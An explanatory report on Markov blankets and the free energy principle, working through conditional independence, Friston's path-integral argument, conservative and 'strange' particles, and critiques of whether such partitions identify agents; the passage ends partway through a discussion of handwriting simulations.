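# Markov Blankets and Agency: Whether Internal, Sensory and Active States Identify Agents in Large Systems

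## What a Markov blanket is and how it divides a system

A Markov blanket is a set of variables whose values, once known, make two other sets of variables statistically independent. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the idea in the 1980s to identify which variables a program reasoning under uncertainty can ignore when answering a question. Since 2013, the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues have treated the blanket as the boundary of a thing, such as a cell or a brain, separating its own states from the rest of the world. They divide the blanket into a sensory part and an active part, and argue that anything divided this way can be described as inferring its surroundings, and that some such things can be described as agents. The general claim is called the free energy principle. Other researchers doubt that the mathematics identifies real boundaries, let alone agents.

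### Conditional independence and Pearl's blanket

Two variables are independent if learning the value of one does not change the probabilities of the other. They are conditionally independent, given some third variable, if the same holds for someone who already knows the third. Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, give the definition as

P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) P(y | z)

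for every combination of values in which z has a probability above zero. Each letter may stand for a whole set of variables.

Pearl recorded such facts in a directed graph called a Bayesian network. Each variable is a node, and arrows run from a variable (the parent) to the variables that depend on it directly (its children). The arrows never form a directed loop. To find a node's Markov blanket, one takes its parents and children and adds any other nodes that have an arrow into one of those children.

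Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, adapt one of Pearl's examples. A house alarm responds to motion, which a burglar or a neighbour's cat may cause. Power surges can also set off the alarm. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, telephone the owner if they hear it, though John has tinnitus and sometimes calls when nothing has rung. The blanket of "motion" contains the burglar and the cat (its parents), the alarm (its child) and the power surge (the alarm's other parent). The blanket of "John calls" contains only the alarm and the tinnitus. If someone already knows the state of both, learning whether there was a burglar doesn't help them predict John's call.

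The blanket includes the children's other parents because knowing a common effect creates a dependence between its causes. Power surges have nothing to do with motion in the house, but once the alarm has gone off, learning that there was no surge makes motion more likely, because something must have triggered the alarm. The surge therefore has to go into the blanket along with the alarm.

What Pearl wanted from all this was permission to ignore things. A program that knows which variables are irrelevant, given what it has already learned, can work with local information only. One early application was simulation, which Chin and Cooper (2013), in *Stochastic Simulation of Bayesian Belief Networks*, describe in a paper first presented in 1987. Say a doctor wants the probability of a disease given some symptoms. An existing method ran the network forwards from causes to effects many times over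 and threw away every run that did not match the symptoms. With 20 or so observations, Pearl pointed out, that could mean nearly all of them. Pearl's alternative held the observed variables at their known values and redrew each remaining variable in turn from its distribution given its neighbours, that is, given its blanket. Chin and Cooper found that this can stick badly. In their example of two variables that copy each other with probability 0.999, both keep the same value for about 500 rounds on average. (Their paper already uses the term "Markov blanket" and refers to Pearl's work of 1987 for it, so the term is a little older than the 1988 book to which later writers usually trace it.)

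Every variable in a network has a blanket in Pearl's sense, including both the power surge and the burglar, so having one does not set a variable apart. Which blanket matters depends on which variable we are asking about. A variable can also have more than one blanket, because adding other variables to a blanket gives a larger one. Pearl and colleagues note that a variable's parents, children and children's other parents do not always form its smallest blanket.

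### Three variables in a chain

Where a network is a single chain, the blanket of any variable in the middle is just its two neighbours. The smallest useful case has three variables: an outside η, a blanket b and an inside μ, in that order. Let them follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero and with this precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance matrix):

[[2, −1, 0], [−1, 2, −1], [0, −1, 2]]

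Inverting it gives variances of 3/4 for the outside, 1 for the blanket and 3/4 for the inside. The blanket has a covariance of 1/2 with each of its neighbours. The outside and inside have a covariance of 1/4, so their correlation is 1/3. The inside therefore carries some information about the outside. An observer who sees only that μ = 1 should guess that η is 1/3.

If the observer also sees b, the remaining covariance between the outside state η and the inside state μ is 1/4 − (1/2 × 1/2)/1 = 0. The best guess for η is then half of b, whatever the value of μ.

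One can see why by writing out the negative logarithm of the density:

−ln p = η² + b² + μ² − ηb − bμ + constant

No term contains both η and μ, so once b is fixed, the expression splits into a part with η alone and a part with μ alone, and the density becomes a product of two densities. The zero in the corner of the matrix is the coefficient of the missing ημ term. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) uses the more general result that two variables are conditionally independent, given all the rest, exactly when the mixed second derivative of −ln p with respect to them is zero.

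Mutual information puts a number on dependence. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ it equals −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which for a correlation of 1/3 comes to about 0.059 nats (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits). The version needed for blankets is conditional mutual information, the dependence left between two variables once a third is known. Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022), in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, use it as their test for a blanket. In the notation of the chain it is

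I(η; μ | b) = Σ p(η, b, μ) ln [ p(η, μ | b) / ( p(η | b) p(μ | b) ) ]

with an integral in place of the sum when the variables are continuous. It is zero if the outside and inside are conditionally independent, and only then. In the chain, knowing b takes the figure from 0.059 nats to zero.

When a blanket fails, conditional mutual information also gives the size of the failure. Replacing the two zeros in the matrix with −½ links the outside and inside directly. The correlation that remains after fixing b is then 1/4, and the conditional mutual information is about 0.032 nats. Ordinary mutual information can't be used instead, because it is zero between the power surge and the motion even though their mutual information conditional on the alarm is positive.

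### Systems that change in time

The chain so far is a snapshot, and the things Friston has in mind persist and move about. The theory therefore starts from an equation of motion, which physicists call a Langevin equation:

rate of change of x = f(x) + ω

Here x is the list of values of all the variables at one moment. The flow f is the part of the change that the present values determine, and ω is a random fluctuation. For a bead on a weak spring in water, f describes the spring pulling the bead back towards the centre at a rate that grows with distance, and ω describes the water molecules jostling it.

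If a thousand such beads start from the same spot, they spread out. After a while the histogram of their positions stops changing, although every bead is still moving. This stable distribution is the steady-state density. Not every system has one, but Friston and colleagues assume one because they take a thing's existence over some period to mean that its density does not change during that period.

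The Gaussian chain turns out to be the steady-state density of a very plain system:

- rate of change of η = −2η + b + noise
- rate of change of b = η − 2b + μ + noise
- rate of change of μ = b − 2μ + noise

provided the three noises are independent of each other and have the right strength (a variance of 2 per unit of time). Leave this running for long enough and the values at any given moment follow the distribution above. At that moment, then, the outside and inside are independent given b.

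In this system, b is a blanket for states, the values of the variables at one time, but not for paths, the whole trajectories of the variables over a period. A full record of b shows how fast b was changing at each moment, and that rate depends on η + μ. If μ was low while b was rising quickly, η was probably high. As in the burglar alarm example, b is a common effect of the outside and the inside, so knowing its history makes its two causes statistically dependent.

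### The four-way partition

Splitting the blanket into two groups, sensory states and active states, ensures that no blanket variable is a common effect of the inside and the outside. The outside directly influences the sensory states but not the active states, while the inside directly influences the active states but not the sensory states. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) writes the result as four flow equations, each with its own independent noise ω, and illustrates it with a single-celled organism.

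| States | Rate of change | No direct influence from | In the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| External, η | f(η, s, a) + ω | internal states | the surroundings |
| Sensory, s | f(s, η, a) + ω | internal states | the surface membrane |
| Active, a | f(a, s, μ) + ω | external states | actin filaments under the membrane |
| Internal, μ | f(μ, s, a) + ω | external states | the states inside the cell |

The function f differs from row to row. Friston calls the internal, sensory and active states together a "particle", whatever its size.

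The cell illustrates which influences are permitted. A chemical in the surrounding fluid acts on the membrane. The membrane acts on the interior and on the actin filaments, which are protein fibres that shape the cell and help it crawl. The interior and the filaments act on each other. The filaments also push on the membrane and on whatever lies around the cell. The equations also allow the membrane to act directly on the surroundings, though a reader may expect senses only to receive. Friston and colleagues defend this by arguing that much biological action goes out through sensory surfaces, with muscles or filaments working beneath them.

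Four influences are forbidden. The surroundings cannot act directly on the interior or on the filaments, and so must go by way of the membrane. The interior cannot act directly on the surroundings or on the membrane, and so must go by way of the filaments. (One figure caption in the path-integral paper has external states influencing active states. The equations and the main text have them influencing sensory states, and the argument depends on the equations.)

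Hipólito, Ramstead and colleagues (2020) point out in *Markov blankets in the brain* that a system can lose any of the permitted influences and keep its Markov blanket structure, but would lose that structure if it gained a forbidden one.

Friston (2019) argues in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* that four groups are the minimum needed to talk about things that have states, though he grants that the division "may sound a bit arbitrary". The later account of the principle adds that no coarser division allows influences to run in only one direction between the blanket and either side of it.

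The cell illustrates the partition "as it would be applied to a single-cell organism", as the caption puts it. The example does not come from recording a cell's variables and finding the forbidden influences absent. In a real cell, for instance, the interior makes the proteins that sit in the membrane. Whether that counts as a direct influence of internal states on sensory states would depend on which variables one recorded and over what period.

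Much depends on the choice of variables, as Hipólito and colleagues show with neurons. They start from a standard model of two connected neurons and label its variables to fit the four equations. The receiving neuron's conductance (how easily current passes through its ion channels) is internal and its voltage is active. The sending neuron's voltage is sensory and its conductance is external. The blanket therefore consists of the two cells' voltages and does not coincide with either cell's membrane. In a second example, a laboratory experiment on one neuron, the injected current is the sensory state and the electrophysiologist is the external state. They add that "sensory" and "active" are only names for statistical constructs. A variable is called sensory or active because of its place in the equations, whether or not anything senses or acts in the everyday meaning.

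### Two conditions

The literature attaches the phrase "has a Markov blanket" to two different properties, and it is worth having a separate definition for each.

The *coupling condition* requires a flow in which internal and external states do not directly influence each other's rates of change, internal states do not directly influence sensory states, and external states do not directly influence active states. One can check this by looking at which variables appear on the right-hand side of each equation of motion.

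The *independence condition* is a requirement on probabilities. Internal and external states are statistically independent given the blanket:

p(η, μ | s, a) = p(η | s, a) p(μ | s, a)

Checking whether a set of states is a Markov blanket requires the joint distribution of the variables, or enough data to estimate it. The set is a blanket if the conditional mutual information between internal and external states, given the set, is zero. The distribution is the steady-state density, except in discussions of paths.

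Under the coupling condition, the internal and external paths are independent given the blanket's path and the starting values. No equation in the four-way partition contains both η and μ, and the noises are independent, so the log-probability of a whole history splits into a part with η and a part with μ, just as the Gaussian density did. For states at steady state, the coupling condition and conditional independence are not equivalent. The three-variable chain, for example, has conditional independence but does not meet the coupling condition, because its single blanket variable responds to both sides.

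### From partitions to agents

Suppose someone has the equations for a large system, or good records of it, and finds that its variables fall into external, sensory, active and internal groups that meet one or both of these conditions. Do the internal, sensory and active states amount to an agent? If not, what else would have to be true of them?

A system can be "large" in two senses. It may have many variables, like a brain recorded at thousands of sites. Aguilera and colleagues tested systems with only six variables each, and they mention other researchers' suggestion that blankets may be guaranteed only in systems with many more, which they regard as speculation. A system may also be large because it combines many agents, or many things with blankets of their own. Friston describes zooming in from a solar system to a planet, a city, its commuters, their brains and the neurons in them.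 He holds that the blankets at each level consist of the states of smaller things with blankets inside them.

Systems with many variables are often made up of several agents, but the two properties can occur separately. A litre of gas has an enormous number of variables and, on most views, no agents. A model of three simple agents joined into a group may have only a dozen variables. A proof or simulation about systems with many variables may therefore leave open whether a group of agents is itself an agent.

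## The view that anything with a blanket can be described as inferring its surroundings

Friston has argued for more than a decade that one can describe the inside of anything with a Markov blanket as holding beliefs about the outside. The assumptions behind the argument have changed a good deal, but the conclusion has changed much less. A "belief" here is a probability distribution. In *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2023), Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, who defend the approach, distinguish this technical sense from the everyday one, in which a belief has a content that can be true or false.

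### The argument from 2013 to 2023

An older version of the argument held that living things must keep their free energy low, because otherwise their sensations would range more and more widely and they would cease to exist. Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, reversed this by arguing that anything that lasts will appear to minimise free energy. He assumed that the system is ergodic, meaning that the share of time it spends in each state settles down in the long run, and that it has a Markov blanket. He thought blankets almost inevitable wherever parts influence each other only at short range, since whatever lies between two distant parts then forms a blanket. A cell has a blanket, but in his view a candle flame does not, because the gas streaming off its surface destroys any pattern of interactions almost at once.

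The derivation starts from the flow. In a system with a stable density, one can split the flow into a part that climbs towards more probable states and a part that circles among equally probable ones, like a path winding up a mountain. Friston noticed something odd about the climb. How probable a state of the whole system is depends on the external states, and yet the internal and active states do not respond to external states directly. They behave "as if they know where they are in the space of external states". His explanation was that their flow is an average over the external states that might lie behind the blanket, weighted by how probable each is given the blanket and the inside. Those weights are what a Bayesian statistician would call a posterior. (Ramstead and colleagues accept that later criticism may have undermined this derivation, and rely on newer ones.)

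Friston also looked for inference in a simulated "soup" of 128 units that push, pull and excite each other at close range. He took eight closely connected units as the interior and tested whether their activity predicted the movements of the 82 units outside. It predicted five of them better than it predicted any unit in a control analysis that ran the external record backwards, and the best-predicted unit was the farthest from the interior. This shows that the inside and outside are statistically dependent, as one would expect of things coupled through a blanket. Friston himself compares it to Huygens's pendulum clocks, which synchronized through tiny movements of the beam they hung from. He leaves open whether the interior was predicting the outside or causing its movements.

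Friston's 2019 monograph extends the argument from soups to everything. He tries to recover quantum, statistical and classical mechanics from one equation of motion, applied to things of increasing size. At each larger scale, the description drops the internal states and keeps only slow averages of the blanket states. He assumes that random noise shrinks as the scale increases. He introduces beliefs only in the third part, for large things whose interiors affect what they do.

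Unlike both of these versions, the path version doesn't need a steady-state density. It concerns the probabilities of whole histories and requires only that the flow f stays the same over the period considered. This makes it more general, since an animal that grows, ages and dies has no steady state over its lifetime. Ramstead and colleagues call it the simplest and most general form of the principle, and it is the version examined here.

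### The path argument step by step

The argument needs a measure of how improbable a path is. For the bead on a weak spring, the bead's position and the flow together fix how hard the water must have kicked it at each moment, and the improbability of a path adds up the squares of those kicks:

−ln p(path) = constant + ∫ (rate of change − f)² / 4Γ dt

where 2Γ is the variance of the noise per unit of time. The negative log-probability on the left is the *surprisal* of the path. It is lowest when there are no kicks at all, so the most likely path is the one on which the bead slides smoothly back to the centre. In the path-integral paper Friston and colleagues use smoother noise and describe a path by its position, velocity, acceleration and so on at one moment. That description is exact if the flow is linear. Otherwise it is accurate only over short periods.

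Now take a thing that satisfies the coupling condition, so that its internal and external paths are independent given the path of the blanket.

For a given blanket path, which is a full record of what the sensory and active states did, there is a most likely internal path, which the internal states follow when their own noise is zero. There is also a posterior, the distribution over the external paths that could have accompanied that record.

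Suppose further that different blanket paths always produce different most likely internal paths. Someone shown the internal path could then work back to the blanket path, and from there to the posterior. In that sense the internal path encodes the posterior, much as the position of a needle encodes a pressure. Friston and colleagues write q for the encoded distribution and define it by

q_μ(η) = p(η | s, a), where μ is the most likely internal path given s and a

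Only a partition for which this holds counts as a particle under their strict definition.

The last step brings in variational free energy:

F(s, a, μ) = D[ q_μ(η) ‖ p(η | s, a) ] − ln p(s, a, μ)

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoded belief and the posterior. It measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they match. The second term is the surprisal of the particle's path. Because the divergence is never negative, free energy can't be lower than surprisal. At the most likely internal path, the divergence is zero by definition and the surprisal is as low as the given blanket path allows, so no other internal path can have a lower free energy.

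Any record of sensory and active states has a most likely internal path and a corresponding posterior over external states, with or without a blanket. Without a blanket, however, the internal states μ would carry information about the external states η that the record lacks. The best available belief would then be p(η | s, a, μ), and a belief based on s and a alone would omit that information.

The Gaussian chain η – b – μ gives a small worked case, for values at one moment rather than paths, with b standing for the whole blanket. The best guess for η there was b/2, and by symmetry the most likely μ is b/2 too, so μ encodes a Gaussian belief centred on μ itself, with variance ½. With b = 1, free energy comes to

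F = (μ − ½)² + [ (μ − ½)² + 1.99 ]

The first term is the divergence, and the bracket is the surprisal. Both are smallest at μ = ½. If noise pushes μ up to 1, the encoded belief is off-centre, the divergence is 0.25 nats, and free energy rises from 1.99 to 2.49.

Free energy also splits another way:

F = D[ q_μ(η) ‖ p(η) ] + E_q[ −ln p(s, a, μ | η) ]

E_q means the average over the encoded belief. The first term, *complexity*, measures how far the belief has moved from the prior, which is what one would assume about the outside before seeing anything. The second term, inaccuracy, is *accuracy* with its sign reversed, and measures how improbable the particle's own states are if the belief is right. In the chain at μ = ½, complexity is about 0.20 nats and inaccuracy about 1.79. A belief that explained the sensations better would have to depart further from the prior.

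Model evidence is the probability of some data under a model, averaged over the hidden causes. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of model evidence, so a thing that keeps its surprisal low also looks as if it is gathering evidence for a model. *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (2021) calls this "self-evidencing" and informally describes it as the view that anything that exists is seeking evidence for its own existence. The model is just the joint distribution of the thing and its surroundings, so this description doesn't require a separate copy of the model inside the thing.

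### When the inside encodes nothing

The one-to-one assumption can fail. Cut the link from b to μ in the chain, and b still separates the inside from the outside. But the most likely μ is now zero whatever b does, while the posterior for η still moves with b. A perfectly insulated interior has a blanket and encodes nothing. A blanket by itself is therefore not enough, even on the authors' own definition. (The assumption is also slightly stronger than necessary. Two blanket paths could share an internal path without harm if they also shared a posterior.)

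For linear systems, one can check whether it holds using a known condition. For nonlinear ones, Friston and colleagues argue that the space of continuous paths has infinitely many dimensions and that many maps between such spaces are one-to-one. This is a reason to expect that it holds for many particles, but it doesn't show whether it holds for any given cell or brain.

In the simplified, state-based account of the principle, Friston and colleagues note that the encoding works only if a thing has more internal states, and more active states, than sensory states. They conclude that the principle applies to large particles with non-trivial interiors. A thermostat with one internal variable and one sensor would not meet this requirement, though the path-integral paper uses a thermostat as an example of very weak "sentience", by which it means behaviour that rests on inference.

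### Inert, active and conservative particles

The lemma so far covers internal paths only. Whether it extends to action depends on what kind of particle one has.

An *inert* particle has no active states. Its internal path may encode beliefs about its surroundings, but its internal states never affect those surroundings. An *active* particle has at least one active state, which is a very weak requirement and doesn't by itself imply that the active states minimise free energy.

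Noise prevents the proof for internal paths from carrying over to actions. If an arm sometimes twitches at random and knocks a cup, someone who has the sensory record can estimate the cup's position better by also learning about the twitch. The active path therefore carries information about the outside that the sensory path does not. The proof carries over only if active and internal paths together are independent of external paths given the sensory path alone.

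That condition holds when the particle has no noise of its own. The sensory path and the starting values then fully determine the active and internal states, so learning about those states adds no information. Friston and colleagues define a *conservative* particle as an active particle in this limit. Its actual path is always its most likely path, and its active and internal states both move down the free energy gradient. Action can't affect complexity, which depends only on the encoded belief, so it can reduce free energy only by improving accuracy. The particle will therefore look as if it acts to make its predictions come true, much as a thermostat acts to bring the measured temperature to the set temperature.

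The argument for thinking that such particles exist is that large things average over many small fluctuations. If 10,000 neurons have independent noise of equal strength, the noise in their average is a hundredth of the noise in one neuron. In the simplified account, Friston and colleagues use this argument to answer the objection that neurons are noisy. They point to the stable brain responses that appear when researchers average over many trials, and they compare studying a single neuron to studying a single molecule to understand how a fluid flows.

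The noise is small in the averages, but whether the averages are the right variables is a further question. Averaging reduces noise well if the fluctuations are independent and much less well if they are shared. Noise common to all 10,000 neurons does not shrink at all. A single brain is also noisy or nearly noiseless depending on how coarsely one describes it. Friston and colleagues say only that one could argue that all macroscopic particles are conservative, and the 2019 monograph treats the loss of noise at larger scales as an assumption. The theory's claim that large things act to minimise free energy therefore depends on that assumption, and having many variables is not enough to support it.

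Removing the noise also removes an awkward symmetry. The simplified account acknowledges that one can swap the label "internal" with "external", and "sensory" with "active", and describe the outside as tracking the inside. In the Gaussian chain, the outside infers the inside exactly as well as the inside infers the outside. Friston and colleagues reply that a conservative particle in a noisy world breaks the symmetry, because only one side of the blanket is free of noise. On this account, a creature differs from its surroundings partly in how predictably each responds.

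### Expected free energy

For conservative particles one can say more about which actions are likely. Write α for the active and internal paths together. The definition of conditional probability gives

−ln p(α) = E[ −ln p(η, s, α) + ln p(η, s | α) ]

where E averages over the external and sensory paths that go with α. Splitting each joint probability in two gives

−ln p(α) = E[ −ln p(η, s) + ln p(η | α) ] + E[ −ln p(α | η, s) + ln p(s | η, α) ]

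The second bracket compares two kinds of leftover uncertainty: about what the particle does, given the outside and its sensations, and about its sensations, given the outside and what it does. A particle without noise has neither, so the bracket vanishes. (With continuous variables both quantities run off to minus infinity as noise disappears. Friston and colleagues deal with this by measuring entropy against a fine grid of points, where its lowest value is zero.)

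One more substitution finishes the derivation. Because the sensory path determines α, learning α as well adds nothing about the outside, and p(η | s) = p(η | s, α). Hence

−ln p(α) = E[ −ln p(s) ] − E[ ln p(η | s, α) − ln p(η | α) ]

The right-hand side is the *expected free energy* of α. Its first term, expected cost, is the expected surprisal of the sensory path. The second, expected information gain, is how far the sensations that go with α would shift beliefs about the outside on average. The most likely course of action is the one with the lowest expected free energy, so a conservative particle will look as if it seeks familiar sensations and tries to find out what is causing them.

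Friston and colleagues illustrate the second tendency with a simulated eye that sees only a small part of a picture at a time. The program's three hypotheses are that the picture shows an upright, an inverted or a rotated face. With preferences switched off, the program moves the eye to wherever the expected gain in information is greatest. Over eight movements, the probability it assigns to the upright face rises, and the eye avoids returning to places it has just inspected, as human eyes tend to do.

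The simulation shows well what the formula can do when a programmer builds it in, but it is less clear how much the derivation tells us about things that nobody has programmed. The derivation treats sensations as undesirable only to the extent that they are improbable, so a thing "prefers" whatever sensations it usually has, and someone in chronic pain would count as preferring pain.

Information gain is also less substantial than it sounds, because for a conservative particle it reduces to the spread of sensations under a given course of action. Friston and colleagues raise this point and reply that noise in the senses can often be treated as a fast-changing part of the outside, which gives the particle something to gain information about. They also split expected free energy into risk (how far the sensations that go with an action depart from the usual ones) and ambiguity (how uncertain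 sensations are once their causes are known). They call ambiguity redundant for conservative particles, where it is constant, but keep it in applications so that simulated agents will seek unambiguous situations.

### "Looks as if"

In the path-integral paper, Friston and colleagues argue that nobody could tell whether minimising free energy explains what happens inside a particle or only describes it. By construction, only blanket states are observable, so the most one can say is that it "looks as if" the inside is inferring the outside.

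They use the same point against panpsychism, the view that everything has some kind of mind. An inert particle has no active states that could reveal any inference, and they give the interior of a black hole as an example. Claims about what exists or what has a mind can therefore concern only active particles.

I don't think this helps them much, because it limits what one may claim without changing the facts. The lemma about internal paths applies to both inert and active particles. The remaining class is also enormous, because a particle needs only one active state to belong to it.

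Internal states are unobservable only as long as the original partition stays intact. Neuroscientists routinely record from inside brains, and Friston and colleagues acknowledge this, describing invasive recording as breaching the blanket. An electrode lets an internal state directly influence something outside, which the coupling condition forbids, but it also lets a scientist check what the interior was doing.

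The simplified account is bolder. There Friston and colleagues ask whether the talk of inference is "just teleological window-dressing", and answer that they have gone beyond "as if". Their reason is that the equation for the most likely internal path has the same form as a Bayesian filter, a standard engineering method for tracking something hidden from noisy measurements. A filter repeatedly predicts where its target will be and then corrects the prediction in the light of new data. In the equation for the internal path,

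rate of change of μ = prediction from its current motion − gradient of F

the first term predicts and the second corrects.

The resemblance is real, but the gradient of F is zero on the most likely path, so the correction is zero for a particle already on that path. A footnote in the path-integral paper calls the longer equation "tautologically equivalent" to the one without the correction. The correction is useful for computing the path from a wrong starting guess.

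### What the lemma adds

The proof would still work if the divergence were replaced by any other quantity that is never negative and is zero on the most likely internal path, because the sum of that quantity and the surprisal would still have its minimum there. Calling the quantity a divergence between beliefs makes it interesting, but it contributes nothing on that path because Friston and colleagues define it to be zero there. They contrast this with ordinary variational inference, in which a program starts with a poor belief and improves it by reducing the divergence.

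The encoded belief therefore leaves little room for errors of inference. In the Gaussian chain, it departs from the posterior only when noise displaces μ. A conservative particle has no such noise, so its belief always equals the best one available given its blanket. It may still be wrong about the world if its sensations are misleading, but it can't reason badly from them, as people and animals evidently can.

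*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2022), a critical review, separates two steps in the case for inference. The first connects the average flow to a gradient of free energy, and the second interprets that connection as inference. The review concentrates on the first step in the steady-state version and finds that only a very narrow class of linear, weakly coupled systems meets the conditions. Ramstead and colleagues reply that such systems are small edge cases. They say that where the most likely external state never changes, there is nothing to track, and the principle applies but is uninformative. The path version avoids much of this dispute about steady states but does not settle whether the connection should be interpreted as inference.

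The complete class theorem of statistics, as Friston and colleagues present it, implies that for any pairing of behaviour with preferences, there are some prior beliefs that make the behaviour optimal. They accept that nobody can tell from outside whether such a description fits what happens inside. If a Bayesian description exists for whatever a thing does, finding one is weak evidence that the thing infers anything.

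Defenders reply that the principle was never meant to be evidence of that kind. Ramstead and colleagues call it a method for building models and deny that it is a metaphysical statement about what things really are. In the simplified account, Friston and colleagues describe it as "(almost) tautological" and say that, as mathematics, it cannot be falsified. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't explain how to throw a ball but provides what is needed to simulate the ball's flight. But a scientist who commits to a specific generative model of a particular creature has a theory that could be proved wrong.

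In one of their simulations, the generative model contains hidden variables that peak one after another, each pulling a simulated finger towards a different place. Forces on the joints cancel the difference between predicted and sensed movement, and the finger traces shapes like handwritten letters. The actual arm obeys Newton's laws and contains no such attracting places. The method therefore works here by departing from the definition on which the lemma rests, which requires the encoded belief to be the correct posterior over what is outside. The belief is instead a useful fiction, and action produces the movements it predicts.

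I find the defence reasonable but limited. Ramstead and colleagues grant that the principle is "vacuously true" of all sorts of particles, including stones, and that it can't distinguish living or conscious things from other things. They regard this as a virtue because it keeps cognition within ordinary physics. But it also means that finding the four-way partition in records of a large system shows only that a certain kind of model is available. Showing that the system infers its surroundings in any stronger sense would require a particular generative model that predicts its behaviour better than models that don't attribute beliefs to it.

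## The view that agency begins when a system must infer its own actions

A stone can have a blanket, and Friston and colleagues do not call it an agent. In the path-integral paper, Friston and colleagues attach "apparent autonomy or agency" to one kind of conservative particle, which they name a *strange* particle. Its active states have no direct influence on its internal states, so the inside can find out what the particle is doing only through the senses, much as it finds out about its surroundings. (The name alludes to the "strange loop" of the writer Douglas Hofstadter, a climb through levels that ends where it began.)

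### How an action becomes a hidden cause

The proposal starts with particles nested inside other particles. A generative model is *deep*, or hierarchical, if it has layers and the causes in one layer depend on those in the layer above. In reading, for instance, a word explains the letters on a page, and each letter explains some marks of ink. Friston and colleagues associate such a model with a particle whose internal states themselves contain a four-way partition. An inner blanket then surrounds the innermost states, and any influence on them must pass through it. The active states on the particle's outer surface therefore do not directly influence some of its internal states.

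In the simplest case, none of them do. An ordinary particle has internal flow f(μ, s, a), and a strange one has

rate of change of μ = f(μ, s)

This rules out a fifth direct influence, in addition to the four that the partition already excludes. Action still affects the internal states, but only indirectly. The internal states change the active states, which change the external or sensory states, and the sensory states then affect the internal states. Active states, like external states, alter what the senses register and are otherwise inaccessible to the internal states, so a model that explains the sensations has to include the particle's own actions among their hidden causes.

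Here is a numerical example of this, invented for this report rather than taken from Friston. A boat's sideways drift is the sum of the current and the push from its own rudder. Both are Gaussian with mean zero, and the current has a variance of 1 and the push a variance of 3. A controller inside the boat senses only the total drift, which it measures as 2. The best estimate divides this total in proportion to the variances, giving 0.5 for the current and 1.5 for the rudder. Each estimate has an error variance of 0.75, and the two errors are equal and opposite because the causes must add up to 2.

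If the rudder is connected directly to the controller, the controller can calculate the current with no uncertainty. A push of 1.5 means the current is 0.5, and a push of −1 means it is 3. Without the connection, the controller would estimate 0.5 in both cases. Hiding the action therefore takes information away from the controller and gives it no new ability, since it has to estimate what it could otherwise have calculated.

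A single internal number μ that copies the reading is enough to encode the belief, since μ/4 is then the estimate for the current and 3μ/4 the estimate for the rudder. Nothing in μ identifies either cause as the boat's own, because every figure would stay the same if a second current with a variance of 3 replaced the rudder.

### Definition 4 and generalised free energy

Definition 4 in the path-integral paper requires a strange particle to be conservative, meaning that it has active states and no noise on its own states. The flow of its internal states must not depend on its active states, and its most likely internal path must encode a belief about the external and active paths together.

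The derivation (equations 29 to 33) begins with how uncertain someone would be about the internal path. Learning the active and external paths, on top of the sensory path, can reduce this uncertainty on average but never increase it. The uncertainty also has a floor, which it reaches when nothing about the internal path remains open. For a particle without noise, the sensory path and the starting values already bring it to the floor, so the other two paths have nothing to add:

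p(μ | s, a, η) = p(μ | s)

The same independence holds in the other direction, so once the sensory path is known, the internal path adds no information about the external and active paths.

The most likely internal path therefore depends on the sensory path alone. Friston and colleagues next assume, as they did for ordinary particles, that different sensory paths produce different internal paths. The internal path then identifies the sensory path, and with it the posterior over everything hidden. They define the encoded belief as

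q_μ(η, a) = p(η, a | s), where μ is the most likely internal path given s

and build a *generalised free energy* around it:

G(s, μ) = D[ q_μ(η, a) ‖ p(η, a | s) ] − ln p(s, μ)

The divergence is zero by definition on the most likely internal path, so G has its minimum there, by the same argument as for variational free energy F. F involves a belief about the outside alone, given both the sensations and the action. In G only the sensations are given, so the belief is about the outside and the action jointly.

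G also splits into complexity and inaccuracy:

G = D[ q_μ(η, a) ‖ p(η, a) ] + E_q[ −ln p(s, μ | η, a) ]

The prior in the first term now covers the particle's likely actions. For a conservative particle, the improbability of a course of action equals its expected free energy, so the prior assigns higher probability to actions that go with familiar sensations and information about their causes. Friston and colleagues describe this as the strange particle's prior belief that it acts like a conservative particle "(because it is)".

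Only the internal path minimises G, while the active path still minimises F, as in any conservative particle. In effect, the internal states infer what the particle is doing and what it should therefore be sensing, and the active states produce those sensations.

### From control to planning

Friston and colleagues describe the change from F to G as a move from *control* as inference to *planning* as inference. A controller cancels the difference between what it predicts and what it senses, as the body does when it sweats to cool down. A planner has beliefs about possible courses of action, and those beliefs depend on what each course would bring about. These correspond to homeostasis and allostasis in biology. Allostasis means adjusting before a need arises, as when someone drinks before a long walk.

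The prior over actions is supposed to supply the planning. But Friston and colleagues add that the distinction depends on how long a period the paths cover, and they are "deliberately vague" about that. The period might be moments for a bacterium following a chemical gradient and much longer for a curious animal. If it is short enough, planning is no more than a reflex, and Definition 4 sets no minimum. A particle whose active states don't influence its internal states is therefore not necessarily a planner.

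In their published reply, *From Physics to Sentience*, Sheikhbahaee, Safron and colleagues (2024) object to this looseness. The path-integral paper assumes that the flow stays constant over "some relevant time interval", and they ask which intervals are relevant and how much change would matter. They also complain that the paper uses "autonomy" and "agency" interchangeably. In their view, a system driven by its own internal dynamics differs from one that plans to achieve goals it explicitly represents.

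*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) treats active inference as the problem of inferring the probabilities of an agent's future sensations, and argues that standard approximation methods can solve it without expected free energy. On this account, placing expected free energy in the prior, as Friston and colleagues do, is one way to build a planner but not the only one.

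### Handwriting and visual search

Two simulations illustrate the theory. The first is the handwriting program. In its model, the finger moves because six places attract it, not because the program applies forces to the joints. Each place has its own hidden variable, and these variables follow equations that biologists use for competing populations.

Friston and colleagues then removed the sensations from the joints, leaving only the sight of the moving finger, as if the program were watching someone else write. One of the six variables had responded to down-strokes but not up-strokes during writing, and it also responded in the watching condition, with a slight delay. They compare this variable to mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal acts and when it sees the same act. *Predictions not commands*, a paper on the motor system, similarly concludes from the simulation that one neural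 representation can prescribe an action in one setting and register someone else's action in another.

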